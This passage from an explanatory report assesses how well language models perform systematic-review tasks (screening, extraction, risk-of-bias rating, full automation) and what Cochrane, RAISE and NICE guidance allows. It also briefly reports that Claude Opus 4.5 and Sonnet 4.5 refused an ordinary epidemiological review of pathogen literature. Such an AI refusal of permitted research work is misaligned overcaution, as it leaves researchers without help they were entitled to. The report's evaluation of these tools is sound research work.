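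The 2026 studies tested more recent models, though not current ones. *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials* (Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT o3, DeepSeek v3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 3 on 100 trials with the 2011 tool and another 100 with RoB 2. Kappa was 0.27 to 0.39 on the 2011 tool and 0.06 to 0.13 on RoB 2. Human reviewers agreed with at most half of any model's high-risk ratings on RoB 2. The models also failed to fetch publicly available trial protocols, even after finding the registration numbers. Reviewers need protocols to check whether investigators reported the outcomes they had planned to. Supplying the human rating for selective reporting hardly changed o3's overall agreement, so strictness in other domains was probably the larger problem.

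Over-cautious models do badly on the overall rating because one false alarm in any domain can make it wrong. If a model wrongly raises a concern in 10% of domains, and its errors are independent, a trial that deserves a low-risk rating in all five domains will be rated low-risk overall only 59% of the time.

As with screening, published tests lag behind model releases. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Risk-of-Bias Assessment* (Lai, Lin and Liu, 2026), published in September 2026, reports a test run between December 2024 and February 2025. The small upgrades that researchers have tried did not improve risk-of-bias judgments much. When Eisele-Metzger and colleagues replaced Claude 2 with Claude 3 Opus and kept the same prompt, overall agreement rose from 42% to 45%, but kappa fell from 0.28 to 0.19. Newer models have improved extraction more clearly, with o3 beating GPT-4o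 by about 14 percentage points on the insomnia trials.

### Which people should a model agree with?

Human ratings are the reference standard for all these scores, but trained people often disagree about the same trial. *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias* cites earlier studies in which agreement between human assessors ranged from 16% to 81%. Eisele-Metzger and colleagues describe a study in which four raters used RoB 2 on 70 trials and reached a kappa of 0.16 for the overall rating, lower than the figure for Claude 2. Chintalapati's raters reached 0.40 on the signalling questions for 20 papers.

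A letter replying to the Claude 2 study argued that its main result is hard to interpret because the human ratings are so noisy. A kappa of 0.22 could mean that the model was wrong or that the Cochrane authors were. The letter recommended comparing models with a panel of experts who have agreed on a protocol and tested it beforehand. It also objected that Claude received only compressed versions of the trial protocols and no supplementary material, whereas the Cochrane authors could consult whatever they needed.

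The human ratings were noisy, but that does not make Claude 2's ratings reliable. Eisele-Metzger and colleagues went back to the trial reports for the 18 most serious disagreements. They sided with the Cochrane authors in six and with Claude in none, and in the other 12 they would have chosen "some concerns", the middle rating. That suggests the human ratings contained many errors and the model's contained more. However, the same researchers had designed the study and knew which ratings came from the model.

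*Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments* (Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the design the letter asked for. It compared three sets of RoB 2 ratings for 50 trials from 50 meta-analyses: the original authors' ratings, those of a new panel that had not seen them, and o3's. The panel gave the same overall rating as the original authors for 54% of trials. o3 matched the panel on 46% and the original authors on 36%.

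A rough calculation suggests that errors in the human ratings probably don't account for all of the model's apparent errors. Suppose each trial has one correct rating out of three, the panel and the original authors each choose it 70% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated and split evenly between the other two ratings. The two groups would then agree on about 54% of trials, as they did. A perfect model would agree with each group on 70% of trials, while agreement of 36% to 46% would correspond to a model that is right on only 38% to 56%. These assumptions are crude, since some trials may have no single correct rating.

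How strict a model appears also depends on which human ratings it is compared with. In Gandhi's study, o3 rated 34% of the trials as high risk, compared with 22% for the panel and 12% for the original authors, who may have been too lenient. Although o3 gave more high-risk ratings than the panel, it identified only five of the 11 trials that the panel considered high risk.

People's ratings agree more when they first agree on how to apply the tool. Eisele-Metzger and colleagues cite a second study by the group that reported the 0.16 figure, in which four raters assessed trials about a single topic. In a pilot, their kappa was −0.15, which is worse than chance. It rose to 0.42 after they wrote instructions for applying RoB 2 to that topic. Huang's reviewers, who had a week of training and resolved their differences by discussion, matched Cochrane's overall rating on 85% of the trials in the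 first group.

Clearer questions can help models too. van der Kuil, Coimbra and colleagues (2026), in *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal*, tested GPT-5 mini and four open models on a 21-item checklist for studies that track groups of people over time. On one yes-or-no item, the models agreed with the human rater only about 10% of the time. Guessing would have produced far more agreement, so the models and the rater probably read the question in opposite ways.

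The researchers used such disagreements to find the badly worded items. They replaced vague terms, split questions that asked two things at once and removed follow-up questions that began with "if". Agreement then improved, even after correcting for chance. The models still made mistakes on individual items, but with the most reliable items they often ranked the studies in much the same order as the human raters. The tolvarin team could do the same before rating its trials, for instance by deciding what share of patients counts as "nearly all" when some data are missing.

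## Has a whole review been done without people?

The tests described so far covered one step at a time, usually with correct input from the step before, so they don't show how well a program would do a whole review. At least one program has gone from a question to a pooled result without human intervention, but it reached a different conclusion from a human review of the same question. The best results come from otto-SR, but it starts from a finished search, and people checked its final numbers.

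### Four tests of otto-SR

Christian Cao and colleagues released the first version of their otto-SR paper in June 2025. According to the project's web page, *Automating Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, the user uploads the records from a literature search and GPT-4.1 screens the abstracts. Gemini 2.0 Flash then converts the remaining papers from PDF to text, GPT-4.1 screens the text, and o3-mini extracts the data.

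Cao and colleagues tested the system in four phases. In the first two, graduate-level researchers working in pairs did the same job for comparison.

| Phase | Material | Reference standard | otto-SR | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | 32,357 records from 5 reviews | The original reviewers' decisions after reading the full papers | Sensitivity 96.7%, specificity 97.9% | Sensitivity 81.7%, specificity 98.1% |
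| Data extraction | 4,495 data points from 495 studies in 7 reviews | The original data after blinded adjudication | 93.1% correct | 79.7% correct |
| Risk of bias | 345 studies from 12 reviews | The original ratings after blinded adjudication | Agreement of 0.98, 0.95 and 0.74 on three rating tools | No comparison group |
| Reproducing and updating reviews | 146,276 records for 12 Cochrane reviews | The published reviews | 114 eligible studies | 64 eligible studies |

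The fourth phase covered a whole issue of Cochrane reviews. According to the first version of the paper, this took two days and would have taken people about 12 work-years.

otto-SR wrongly excluded a median of zero studies per review, and the middle half of the reviews ranged from 0 to 0.25. With 12 reviews and the usual method of calculating quartiles, an upper figure of 0.25 means that nine reviews lost nothing and the tenth lost one study. So three of the 12 reviews lost at least one.

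Some of the 50 additional studies may be trials published after the original searches, because the team both repeated and updated the reviews. In the first version, Cao and colleagues estimated that the original authors had probably missed a median of two eligible studies per review.

The main result became statistically significant in two reviews and stopped being significant in one. A result is significant when its confidence interval excludes "no effect", and that can change without the original estimate being wrong. Suppose five equally large tolvarin trials show a benefit of 0.5 migraine days with a standard error of 0.3. The 95% interval runs from −0.09 to 1.09, so the result isn't significant. If four more trials of the same size find the same average benefit, the standard error falls to 0.22 and the interval runs from 0.06 to 0.94, so the result becomes significant.

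### Did it beat good reviewers?

otto-SR's human pairs found a smaller share of the eligible studies than even single screeners found in Gartlehner's trial (86.6%), where pairs found 97.5%. The two tests aren't quite alike, because Gartlehner's covered only abstracts and Cao's counted studies lost at either stage. But if otto-SR's human pairs had kept 97.5% of the eligible studies at the abstract stage, they would have had to reject 16% of those after reading them in full to finish at 81.7%.

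Human reviewers also did badly in Cao (2024), an earlier preprint from the same team, where their sensitivity averaged 75.1% and ranged from 44.1% to 100%. Elicit, which sells a competing tool and so has no incentive to overstate human performance, reports 98% for pairs of human reviewers. Cao's reviewers may have struggled because they were applying criteria that other people had written, without knowing the definitions those people had in mind. otto-SR had the same disadvantage but still reached 96.7% sensitivity.

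In the tolvarin review, otto-SR would miss one or two of the 50 eligible trials, the human reviewers it was compared with would miss about nine, and a pair as good as Gartlehner's would miss about one. The evidence therefore suggests that otto-SR screens about as well as a good pair of people, but not that it screens better. Doing as well in a fraction of the time would still be a strong reason to use it.

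The extraction result is harder to interpret. The human accuracy of 79.7% is lower than the roughly 85% implied by the usual estimate of human extraction errors. *meta-pipe* (Lin and Yeh, 2026), which describes another automated system, notes that otto-SR's evaluation used a language model as the judge. Models tend to favour their own outputs, according to research cited in *PARIS*, although nobody has measured whether that happened here. Even if the 93.1% is right, 69 of the tolvarin team's 1,000 values would be wrong.

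How the reference standard was adjudicated could also affect the comparison. If adjudicators worked out each answer from the paper, the standard should be better than the original reviewers' data. If they chose between the original answer and otto-SR's, the standard would move towards otto-SR's answers whenever both seemed acceptable.

That might help explain the agreement of 0.98 on RoB 2, a tool on which other models have barely beaten chance and trained people often disagree. The statistic also matters, because Cao and colleagues used Gwet's AC2, which, unlike kappa, stays high when almost all studies have the same rating. Suppose a model and a reviewer each rate 96 of 100 trials as low risk and the other four as high risk, but never pick the same high-risk trial. They agree on 92 trials. Kappa is −0.04, slightly worse than chance, but Gwet's coefficient is 0.91, even though the model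 found none of the trials the reviewer rated high risk.

Leakage may also have inflated the scores, because some of the test reviews may have been in GPT-4.1's training data. Leakage is a weaker explanation for the additional Cochrane studies, because the original reviews did not list them, although other reviews in the training data may have.

### What people did in the Cochrane test

Two people reviewed every discrepancy, and two people verified the screening and extraction outputs before the team pooled them. The three changed results therefore came from otto-SR's work after human verification. They don't show how many results would have changed, or in which direction, if the team had pooled otto-SR's raw output. Checking discrepancies also can't reveal a study that both otto-SR and the original authors missed.

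Cao and colleagues became more cautious about describing this as automation. In the first version, they concluded that language models can "autonomously conduct and update systematic reviews with superhuman performance". In the revised abstract, they describe "high performance" on three tasks, mention the human verification, and omit the two-day figure. But Cao still uses "superhuman" in a May 2026 conference abstract and says there that otto-SR outperformed human pairs.

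The developers designed and ran these tests themselves, and outsiders have had little chance to repeat them. UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*, a guide for health librarians, reports that the tool had not been publicly released as of 2026. The guide's compiler had spoken to the developers but could not assess the tool without access. *LUMEN* (Huang and Lin, 2026) listed the otto-SR paper as under review in June, and *PARIS* still listed it as a preprint in November. There seems to be no published outside replication, and no published reply from Cao's team to these criticisms.

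### Systems that start from a question

Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues (2026), in *AutoSynthesis*, came closer to a review without people. They gave their system a one-sentence question about whether messages written by language models persuade people more than other messages do. The system wrote the protocol and the search, read the papers, extracted the statistics and pooled them. It retrieved only 28 records, partly because the developers cap the number from each database, and included eight studies in the final analysis.

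Researchers compared AutoSynthesis's result with *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), a human review by Hölbling and colleagues. AutoSynthesis found five of the seven studies in the human review. Its search missed one, and it couldn't download the other. It also included three studies that the human review had not. One was newer, and one was a preprint on a site the human reviewers had not searched. The third was included by mistake, because it measured which messages people preferred, not whether the messages persuaded them.

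The human reviewers found a standardised effect of 0.02, with an interval from −0.048 to 0.093, and concluded that there was too little evidence of any difference. AutoSynthesis found 0.143, with an interval from 0.059 to 0.226, so a reader of its report would conclude that language models are more persuasive. Taherinezhad and colleagues consider the two estimates broadly similar because they are within 0.20 of each other. But by the usual rule of thumb 0.2 is a small effect, so a tolerance of 0.20 can't distinguish a small effect from none. The newer study may justify some of the difference. The developers don't regard the system as a replacement for experts and think it would be most useful for updating good existing reviews.

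Huang and Lin's system, LUMEN, has a better record on medical questions. It uses 11 agents, which are language models with separate jobs, to do everything from planning the search to drafting the paper. They ran it on five questions that published meta-analyses had already answered, for a median cost of $22.65 per review. On all 13 outcomes they could compare, LUMEN's effect was in the same direction as the published one. For a class of heart failure drugs, all four of its estimates were within 1% of the published ones.

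Agreement on direction is a weak test for the other outcomes. In the tolvarin example, entering one standard error as a standard deviation cut the pooled benefit from 0.9 days to 0.4, but the result would still have passed this test. LUMEN produced 34 pooled analyses, 21 of which had no published result to compare with.

The extra agents helped with extraction. LUMEN extracts data from each paper three times, and another model settles the differences. When Huang and Lin had a single model extract the data once, the odds ratio for one complication of gallbladder surgery came out as 0.88 instead of 2.15, a slight reduction in the odds instead of a doubling. In screening, the agents did no better than the best single model. On two benchmark reviews, LUMEN found nine of 10 and 36 of 38 eligible studies, and every setup they tried missed the same study in each review.

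Automated reports can also leave out eligible studies that the system has already found. *MetaSyn* (Xie, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested systems on 86 published meta-analyses from Nature Portfolio journals. The best search put 91.7% of the included articles among its first 200 results, but no system listed more than 51.2% in its final report. Even when GPT-5.4 received only the correct articles, its reports listed just 48% of them. Most of the systems wrote the report from titles and abstracts in a single step, and the one that decided on each article separately listed only 39.3%. Between 51% and 62% of the reports gave the right overall conclusion, which could be positive, negative or mixed.

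### Wrong numbers in finished reports

*MetaRigor* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) followed errors through to the final report. The researchers compared their own system, also called MetaRigor, with meta-pipe and two general-purpose agents that can write and run code, Codex and OpenHands. Each system worked on seven reviews, starting at data extraction, so the results leave out any losses in searching and screening. The researchers checked the extracted data, quality ratings and final manuscripts against 2,133 reference facts.

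| System | Reference facts reported correctly | Share of reported facts that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MetaRigor | 1,539 (72%) | 17% |
| Codex | 1,310 (61%) | 26% |
| OpenHands | 970 (45%) | 40% |
| meta-pipe | 814 (38%) | 34% |

Some errors were hard to spot because the numbers were real. One review measured deaths among stroke patients within 90 days of a procedure to remove a blood clot. In one trial, 68 of 177 treated patients died, compared with 71 of 171 in the other group. OpenHands reported 42 of 178 and 44 of 174, which were the deaths in hospital. Both pairs of figures suggest slightly fewer deaths with the procedure, so the final result would not look odd. For another trial, meta-pipe reported 58 patients with a very poor outcome instead of 36, and the error carried into the statistics and the manuscript.

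MetaRigor makes this kind of mistake less likely by labelling each result with its study, comparison, population, outcome and time point, and keeping that label through every later step. Ordinary software does the calculations and applies fixed rules. When the developers moved some of those rules back to the model, the share of high-risk ratings MetaRigor caught fell from 69% to 15%. The developers still recommend that researchers check the output independently.

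Lin and Yeh designed meta-pipe with five points where a person must make a decision, but they published no accuracy figures for it. They calculate that ten steps, each 95% accurate, would together be right only 60% of the time. They think this overstates the danger, because people correct some errors and the statistical software doesn't add model errors. Given otto-SR's results, they concede that nobody has yet shown whether the human checkpoints make the review more accurate, and they regard them as a way to build trust.

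Results on infectious diseases are less encouraging. *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) compared five models with expert reviewers on 16,248 articles about dangerous pathogens. On a scale that combines precision and sensitivity, the best scores were 0.77 for abstracts and 0.87 for full papers, but no model averaged more than 0.67 for data extraction. The researchers also planned to test Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, but those models refused the task. They concluded that the tested models were not reliable enough to work unsupervised on these reviews. *ReviewPilot* (2026) describes a system that lets researchers inspect and revise its work, and reports that it scored higher on the same group's data.

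Other developers have tested systems designed to work with a person. *Completing A Systematic Review in Hours instead of Months* (2025) describes an interactive system that nine domain experts helped to evaluate on 15 existing biomedical reviews. The system scored 15.6% higher for quality than a program that writes literature surveys automatically, but the higher score doesn't establish that its facts were right. *AutoForest* (2026) covers the narrower task of producing the charts that show each study's result beside the pooled one. Its developers tested it on 32 charts from 18 Cochrane reviews, both with and without a person's help.

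PARIS, which uses 15 agents to turn a research goal into a draft manuscript, has the weakest evidence. Its developers ran it on two topics. The review of chatbots and university students included 100 of 388 records, and the review of AI tools for systematic reviews included 123 of 131. The developers did not compare either review with a human one, and another agent in the same system judged the quality of the drafts. When they audited the runs, they found incomplete searches and study counts that changed as work passed between agents. PARIS is supposed to pause at three points for a researcher's decision, but they found that some of those decisions were unrecorded or delegated.

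## Is there any step that may run without a person?

Two steps already run largely unsupervised. Cochrane lets a program discard records that do not describe randomised trials, and review teams routinely let software delete duplicates. Neither job needs a language model. The review organisations' rules do not rule out letting a language model exclude records by a review's own criteria, but this is harder to justify because a single review seldom contains enough eligible studies to show that the model is safe.

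### Cochrane's trial classifier

About 90% of Cochrane reviews aim to include only randomised trials, but a broad search can return 20 other records for every trial. *Machine learning reduced workload with minimal risk of missing studies* (Thomas, McDonald and colleagues, 2021) describes the classifier that Cochrane uses to remove many of these other records. It is a support vector machine, an older kind of program that lists the words in each record and learns which words separate trials from everything else. The team trained it on 280,620 records that Cochrane Crowd volunteers had labelled.

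Cochrane's search specialists decided in advance that the classifier had to keep at least 99% of trials, however little work that saved. To set the cut-off, the team scored 49,025 older records whose full papers other researchers had already checked, and chose the score that kept 99% of the 1,587 trials among them. At that cut-off, the classifier discarded 58% of the records, including about 16 trials.

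The team then tried the same cut-off on trials from 4,296 published Cochrane reviews. Of the 44,007 trials with enough text to classify, the classifier lost 224 (0.5%), meaning it rejected every report of them. These losses affected 178 reviews. During 2018, the classifier spared the volunteers from checking 185,039 of 449,480 records.

The result depends on sending any record with an abstract under 400 characters or a title under 15 straight to people. When Thomas and colleagues ran the classifier on every record, the loss rose from 0.5% to 6.2%. In the tolvarin review, people would therefore read the 600 or so records that have only a title. At the 58% rate, the classifier would discard about 5,450 of the other 9,400. It would lose 0.5% of the 50 eligible trials, or one trial in every four reviews of that size.

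The test used trials that reviewers had already found, so it can't show how the classifier would handle trials that every earlier search missed. Older trials were much more likely to be among the 224 lost trials, and nearly all the training records were in English. Thomas and colleagues did not measure how the lost trials would have changed the reviews' results. But the usual alternative, Cochrane's standard search filter, loses trials too. The filter is a fixed string of search terms that found 98.5% of trials in an earlier test, and nobody reads the records it leaves out.

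The classifier now runs outside Cochrane as well, including in the review software Covidence. England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes guidelines and assesses treatments for the health service, describes how it uses the classifier in a public record titled *Cochrane Randomised Controlled Trials (RCT) Classifier*. If a reviewer ticks the option to exclude non-trials, the software removes every record that scores below 0.244, without showing the scores. A second reviewer screens 10% of the studies without seeing the first decisions, and committee members and outside stakeholders can point out missing trials later. NICE's staff seldom use the option, because they usually search for trials and systematic reviews together, and the classifier isn't suitable for mixed searches.

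A newer classifier saves more work at the same sensitivity. Qin, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning for identifying randomised controlled trials when conducting systematic reviews*, combined four small, earlier-generation language models that read text but do not write it. At 99% sensitivity, their classifier cut the number of records people needed to read by 74% to 86% on three test sets. They still advise teams to check a random sample of the records it excludes.

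### Deleting duplicates

Duplicate removal also saves a lot of reading. In the tolvarin search, it cut 13,000 hits to 10,000. Programs typically compare titles, authors, years and journals, and treat two records as the same if they match closely enough, so this step has a cut-off too. If the cut-off is too strict, someone reads the same abstract twice, but if it is too loose, the software deletes a paper that isn't a duplicate and the team never sees it.

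Suppose a tolvarin trial's 12-week and one-year results appeared in the same journal under almost identical titles. A loose deduplication rule might keep only the one-year paper. The team would still know the trial exists, but it could miss the 12-week result the review protocol asks for.

In a set of slides, *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, Thomas and Hair advise developers to test these programs on records that were not used to build them, and warn that groups of duplicates complicate the scoring. For example, three copies of one record make three pairs. A program that links the first copy to the second and the second to the third has found only two of the pairs, yet it would delete the right two records. Linking in chains can also merge papers that do not belong together, such as the 12-week and one-year papers if a conference abstract resembles both.

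Thomas and Hair set no passing threshold for removing duplicates, and people probably accept automation here because the results are easy to check. Every deleted record should match one that was kept, and a reviewer can compare the two without knowing anything about migraine or the inclusion criteria. When a screening program rejects a record, there is no matching record to compare it with.

### Letting models decide when they agree

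Selective automation tries to separate the cases a model can handle from the ones it can't. One version accepts a decision only when several models all give the same answer. Hilkenmeier, Stoltenberg and Stierle (2026), in *Using full agreement across multiple large language models for title-and-abstract screening*, tested this on six datasets with three models each and compared it with a simple majority vote.

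| Dataset | Records | Records on which all three models agreed | Sensitivity on those records | Sensitivity of a majority vote on all records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bannach-Brown | 200 | 157 (79%) | 97% | 96% |
| Meijboom | 132 | 75 (57%) | 100% | 100% |
| Menon | 173 | 106 (61%) | 85% | 81% |
| Measles | 1,998 | 1,633 (82%) | 88% | 84% |
| The team's own review, decisions by human consensus | 471 | 402 (85%) | 98% | 92% |
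| The team's own review, at least one human rating | 2,499 | 2,049 (82%) | 99% | 93% |

Hilkenmeier and colleagues conclude that full agreement performs better, and the differences are statistically significant. Some improvement was almost inevitable, though, because requiring full agreement sets aside the records on which the models disagree, which tend to be the hard ones. The last two rows also overlap, since the search returned only 2,514 different records. All the models are now old.

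The published rates imply that all three models rejected four of about 27 records that people had kept in the Menon dataset, and roughly 60 such records in the measles dataset. Under the agreement rule, no person would have looked at any of these records again.

Hilkenmeier and colleagues do include a safeguard. Several people first screen 10% to 20% of the records and settle their disagreements, and the team then compares the models' decisions with theirs. If the models fall short of a standard set in advance, the team returns to screening by hand, having lost little time. Otherwise, at least one person decides on every record where the models disagree. If the tolvarin team screened 1,000 records first and the models agreed on 80% of the rest, people would read 2,800 records instead of 10,000.

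But those first 1,000 records would contain only about five eligible trials. Even if the models found all five, their true sensitivity could be as low as 55%. A sample of 2,000 would contain about ten, and if the models found them all, their sensitivity could still be as low as 74%. The safeguard would catch a model that completely misunderstands the criteria, but it could easily fail to detect one that misses a tenth of the eligible trials.

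### Why agreement proves less than it seems to

If three models each missed 10% of eligible trials and their mistakes were unrelated, all three would miss only 1 in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). The tolvarin team could then safely let the models exclude any record that all three rejected.

Now suppose that 5% of eligible trials, such as the one in people aged 16 to 65, have abstracts that mislead every model. Each model still misses 10% overall, because it also independently misses about 5.3% of the remaining trials. Together, the three models now miss about 5% of eligible trials, fifty times as many as before. Adding a fourth and a fifth model would hardly help, because almost all of these trials mislead every model.

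Different models are likely to share some mistakes. They read the same abstract, which may leave out the deciding fact, and usually receive the same prompt, so a badly worded criterion can mislead all of them. They have also learned from much of the same text. In each of two reviews, every setup that LUMEN's developers tried missed the same study. In OLIVER's psychosis review, Grok 4 Fast found 31 of 71 studies alone and still 31 when paired with GPT-5 nano.

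People's mistakes seem to overlap less. In Gartlehner's trial, single screeners missed 13.4% of relevant studies and pairs missed 2.5%, compared with the 1.8% expected if two people's mistakes were unrelated. A person and a program may also complement each other well. When Qin and colleagues paired one reviewer with their classifier and sent disagreements to another person, sensitivity rose from 91.9% to 99.8%, although they were only looking for randomised trials.

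Asking one model several times is weaker still. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hida, Ribeiro and Yahata, 2026) ran 12 models five times each on 518 papers from two software engineering reviews. In the first review, Claude 3 Haiku and a small Llama model had exactly the same accuracy in all five runs, but it was only 61%. GPT-4o was the most accurate model there, at 83%, but varied more between runs than almost all the others. A model that misreads the criteria can misread them the same way every time. Similarly, Eisele-Metzger's team found that Claude 2's consistent risk-of-bias ratings were no more accurate than its inconsistent ones.

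A unanimity rule can still work well on some reviews. Hida and colleagues cite a test by Thode and colleagues on two software engineering datasets, in which such a rule had 99% sensitivity and 27% of the records it kept were relevant. A team can't tell beforehand whether the rule will perform on its own review as it did in that test or as it did on the Menon dataset.

### Letting a score decide

The other version of selective automation relies on a score. The HEDCO Institute at the University of Oregon, which reviews education research, used this approach for three reviews that it updates regularly, on preventing depression in schools, preventing anxiety in schools, and the four-day school week. The tool is a classifier in the commercial program DistillerSR, not a language model. It learns from the reviewers' earlier decisions and gives each record a score from 0 to 1. Trevino explains how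 the team chose its cut-offs in *Harnessing AI to accelerate screening in systematic reviews*.

The team compared the scores with its own past decisions. In the depression review, a cut-off of 0.15 would have correctly dropped over 5,000 records, 42% of the total, and wrongly dropped seven that the screeners had kept. At 0.10, the program could drop about 30% of records across the three reviews with almost no wrong exclusions. Every study that was included in a review had scored above 0.3. The institute settled on four score bands.

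| Score | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | The program drops the record |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | One person and the program |
| 0.3 to 0.9 | Two people |
| Above 0.9 | The program keeps the record for full-text reading |

In the first round of updates, the program decided on 37% of the records without a person, and about another third needed only one reviewer. Trevino estimates that the team saved four weeks and about half its manual screening, and that the rate of wrongly excluded records was virtually zero.

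These are sensible cut-offs, and the gap between 0.1 and 0.3 leaves a margin for error. But the evidence for them is weaker than the phrase "virtually zero" suggests. The team chose the cut-offs using the same decisions on which it counted the errors. If the classifier had also learned from those decisions, its scores would look more reliable than they are. Trevino also does not describe anyone reading the new records that the program dropped. The method suits a review that a team has already completed once, because the classifier learns from past decisions, and the tolvarin team would have none.

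Language models can produce scores without any training. *Compact large language models for title and abstract screening in systematic reviews* reports tests in which small models rated each record. Cut-offs of 50 and 75 gave the best balance between keeping eligible studies and saving work, and GPT-4o-mini cost $0.14 to $1.93 per review. But a rating of 75 does not mean a 75% chance of eligibility. Thomas and colleagues adjusted their classifier's scores against thousands of records with known answers so that the scores would behave roughly like probabilities. The OLIVER models' ratings of their own confidence were badly wrong on the psychosis review. DESTINY, a project that develops review tools for climate and health, lists how to get confidence scores when language models screen as an unsolved problem in its *Research questions*.

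### What a clean audit proves

A team that lets a model exclude records can check some of them afterwards. Suppose a language model excludes 4,000 of the tolvarin records, and a reviewer reads 300 of them at random and finds no eligible trial. If 1% of the excluded records were eligible, the chance of finding none in 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. So the audit can rule out rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. At a rate of 1%, the model would have missed 40 trials, and the whole review has only 50.

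(There is a shortcut for this. When a check finds no errors, the highest plausible error rate is about three divided by the number of items checked.)

Forty lost trials is the worst case consistent with the audit. A smaller loss is more plausible but much harder to detect. The table shows how often an audit of 300 records would miss every lost trial, and how many records the reviewer would have to read for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

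| Eligible trials among the 4,000 excluded records | Chance that 300 checks find none | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 3,800 |
| 2 | 86% | about 3,100 |
| 5 | 68% | about 1,800 |
| 10 | 46% | about 1,030 |
| 40 | 4% | about 290 |

If the model had lost five trials, a tenth of the evidence, the audit would still find none of them two times out of three. The reviewer would have to read nearly half of the excluded records to make missing all five unlikely, which would use up much of the time the model saved. NICE's 10% check would cover 400 of the 4,000 records, and if it found no lost trials, the model could still have lost up to about 30.

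Reviewers could instead check the records just below the cut-off, or those on which the models nearly disagreed. They would probably find more mistakes that way, but they could no longer use the result to put an upper limit on the number of relevant records left unread.

Cochrane avoided this problem by asking whether a paper reports a randomised trial, a question that is the same in every review. The team could therefore collect 44,007 known trials and measure the loss to within about a tenth of a percentage point. The loss can't be measured that precisely for the tolvarin criteria, because nobody can collect that many trials that meet them.

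A random audit is more informative for data extraction. If a reviewer checked 300 of the tolvarin team's 1,000 extracted values at random and found none wrong, they could be 95% confident that at most eight of the 1,000 were wrong. But current models would seldom pass such an audit. At otto-SR's error rate of about 7%, the sample would contain about 21 wrong values.

### What the review organisations allow

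In November 2025, Flemyng and colleagues set out the joint position of four organisations that publish reviews: Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration (social policy), JBI (health research) and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence. It states that AI "should be used with human oversight". Authors remain responsible for the review, must show that the tool will not undermine it, and must report any AI that makes or suggests a judgement, for instance about eligibility or risk of bias.

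Human oversight can't mean checking every item, because the statement's definition of AI includes simple rule-based programs and trained classifiers, and Cochrane's own trial classifier discards records that nobody reads. In June 2026, Flemyng explained that a team meets the requirement if it has assessed the tool, shown that the tool will not compromise the review, and reported its use. She describes oversight as a conscious, justified decision to use AI. A team could meet this requirement and still let a model exclude 4,000 records alone, although Flemyng also says that having no way to monitor or audit a tool is a reason to reject it.

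The details are in RAISE, which more than 30 researchers have written in stages since 2024. In its third paper, on choosing tools, a team assesses a tool's purpose, underlying data, performance, usability, licence and documentation, then decides whether to proceed, proceed with mitigations or not proceed. Flemyng's reasons not to proceed include performance claims that rest only on the developers' own studies, which would currently count against otto-SR.

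RAISE also sorts uses of AI into five categories:

- acceptable for use
- human verification required
- validation within the review required
- exploratory and supplementary
- not acceptable

According to Flemyng, RAISE 3 currently recommends "proceed with mitigations" for every tool built on a language model. The review team must either have people verify the output or run a study within their own review to validate the tool. Thomas and Hair, who presented the guidance to a US committee, define verification as checking that the outputs are correct, for example when a tool drafts text or translates search queries. They define validation as showing that the tool works well enough for the particular review, and they apply it to screening, data extraction and quality assessment.

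*Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis*, a guide by the software company Nested Knowledge, summarises the ratings by task as of April 2026. The company sells tools for most of these tasks and says the summary is its own interpretation, but its ratings for screening, extraction and risk of bias match those Thomas and Hair presented.

| Task | Rating | What the guidance asks of people |
|---|---|---|
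| Searching | Exploratory and supplementary | Run a traditional search as well |
| Screening | Validation within the review | Test the model on this review, and give it worked examples if the criteria are complex |
| Data extraction | Validation within the review | Look for invented and missing values, and test again in each new field |
| Risk-of-bias assessment | Validation within the review | Keep the human assessment and use the model as a supplement |
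| Combining results across studies | Not acceptable for language models | Use statistical software, and understand any code that a model writes for it |
| Drafting text | Exploratory and supplementary | Rewrite thoroughly, and leave the interpretation of results to people |

Nested Knowledge reads the guidance as letting a team use outputs without checking all of them only if validation shows that they are adequate. The guidance therefore permits a language model to exclude records alone, but few reviews can meet the condition. The tolvarin review has 50 eligible trials, and proving a sensitivity above 95% takes at least 59 eligible trials. The guidance also sets no pass mark, and the limits in Cochrane's CESAR study are used only to drop failing tools. A team that reports validating a model on 1,000 records might have tested it on only five eligible studies.

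RAISE is stricter about stopping partway through a ranked list, a shortcut that many teams already use. Nested Knowledge quotes it as calling the usual stopping rules "largely overconfident", and it advises teams to state this limitation if they rely on ranking.

### What national bodies say

NICE has a separate policy for the evidence that drug companies and others submit to it. *Our position on the use of AI in evidence generation and reporting* states that AI should augment human involvement, not replace it, with a capable and informed person in the loop. Submitters must declare and justify their use of AI, present validation results, and discuss their plans with NICE beforehand. A companion page, *How this position statement was developed*, lists screening by language models among possible uses and describes data extraction as less well established. NICE says that listing a use does not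 mean endorsing it, and that it will review the position if significant new evidence appears.

In slides from February 2026, NICE (2026) gives a complete systematic review by models "trusted to perform without human intervention" as an example of what AI might one day do in assessing treatments. This vision is for NICE's research programme and does not change what companies may submit.

Germany's equivalent body, IQWiG, hosts training slides that come close to describing selective automation. In *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis*, Flemyng and Lenkewitz imagine a government that quickly needs a regularly updated review of public health measures against the effects of climate change. If the screening tool performs acceptably, it may make the decisions, provided that it flags disagreements and people can audit every decision. If it does not perform acceptably, it may only make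 suggestions. Lenkewitz works at IQWiG, but the slides cover the RAISE guidance and do not set rules for IQWiG's own reviews.

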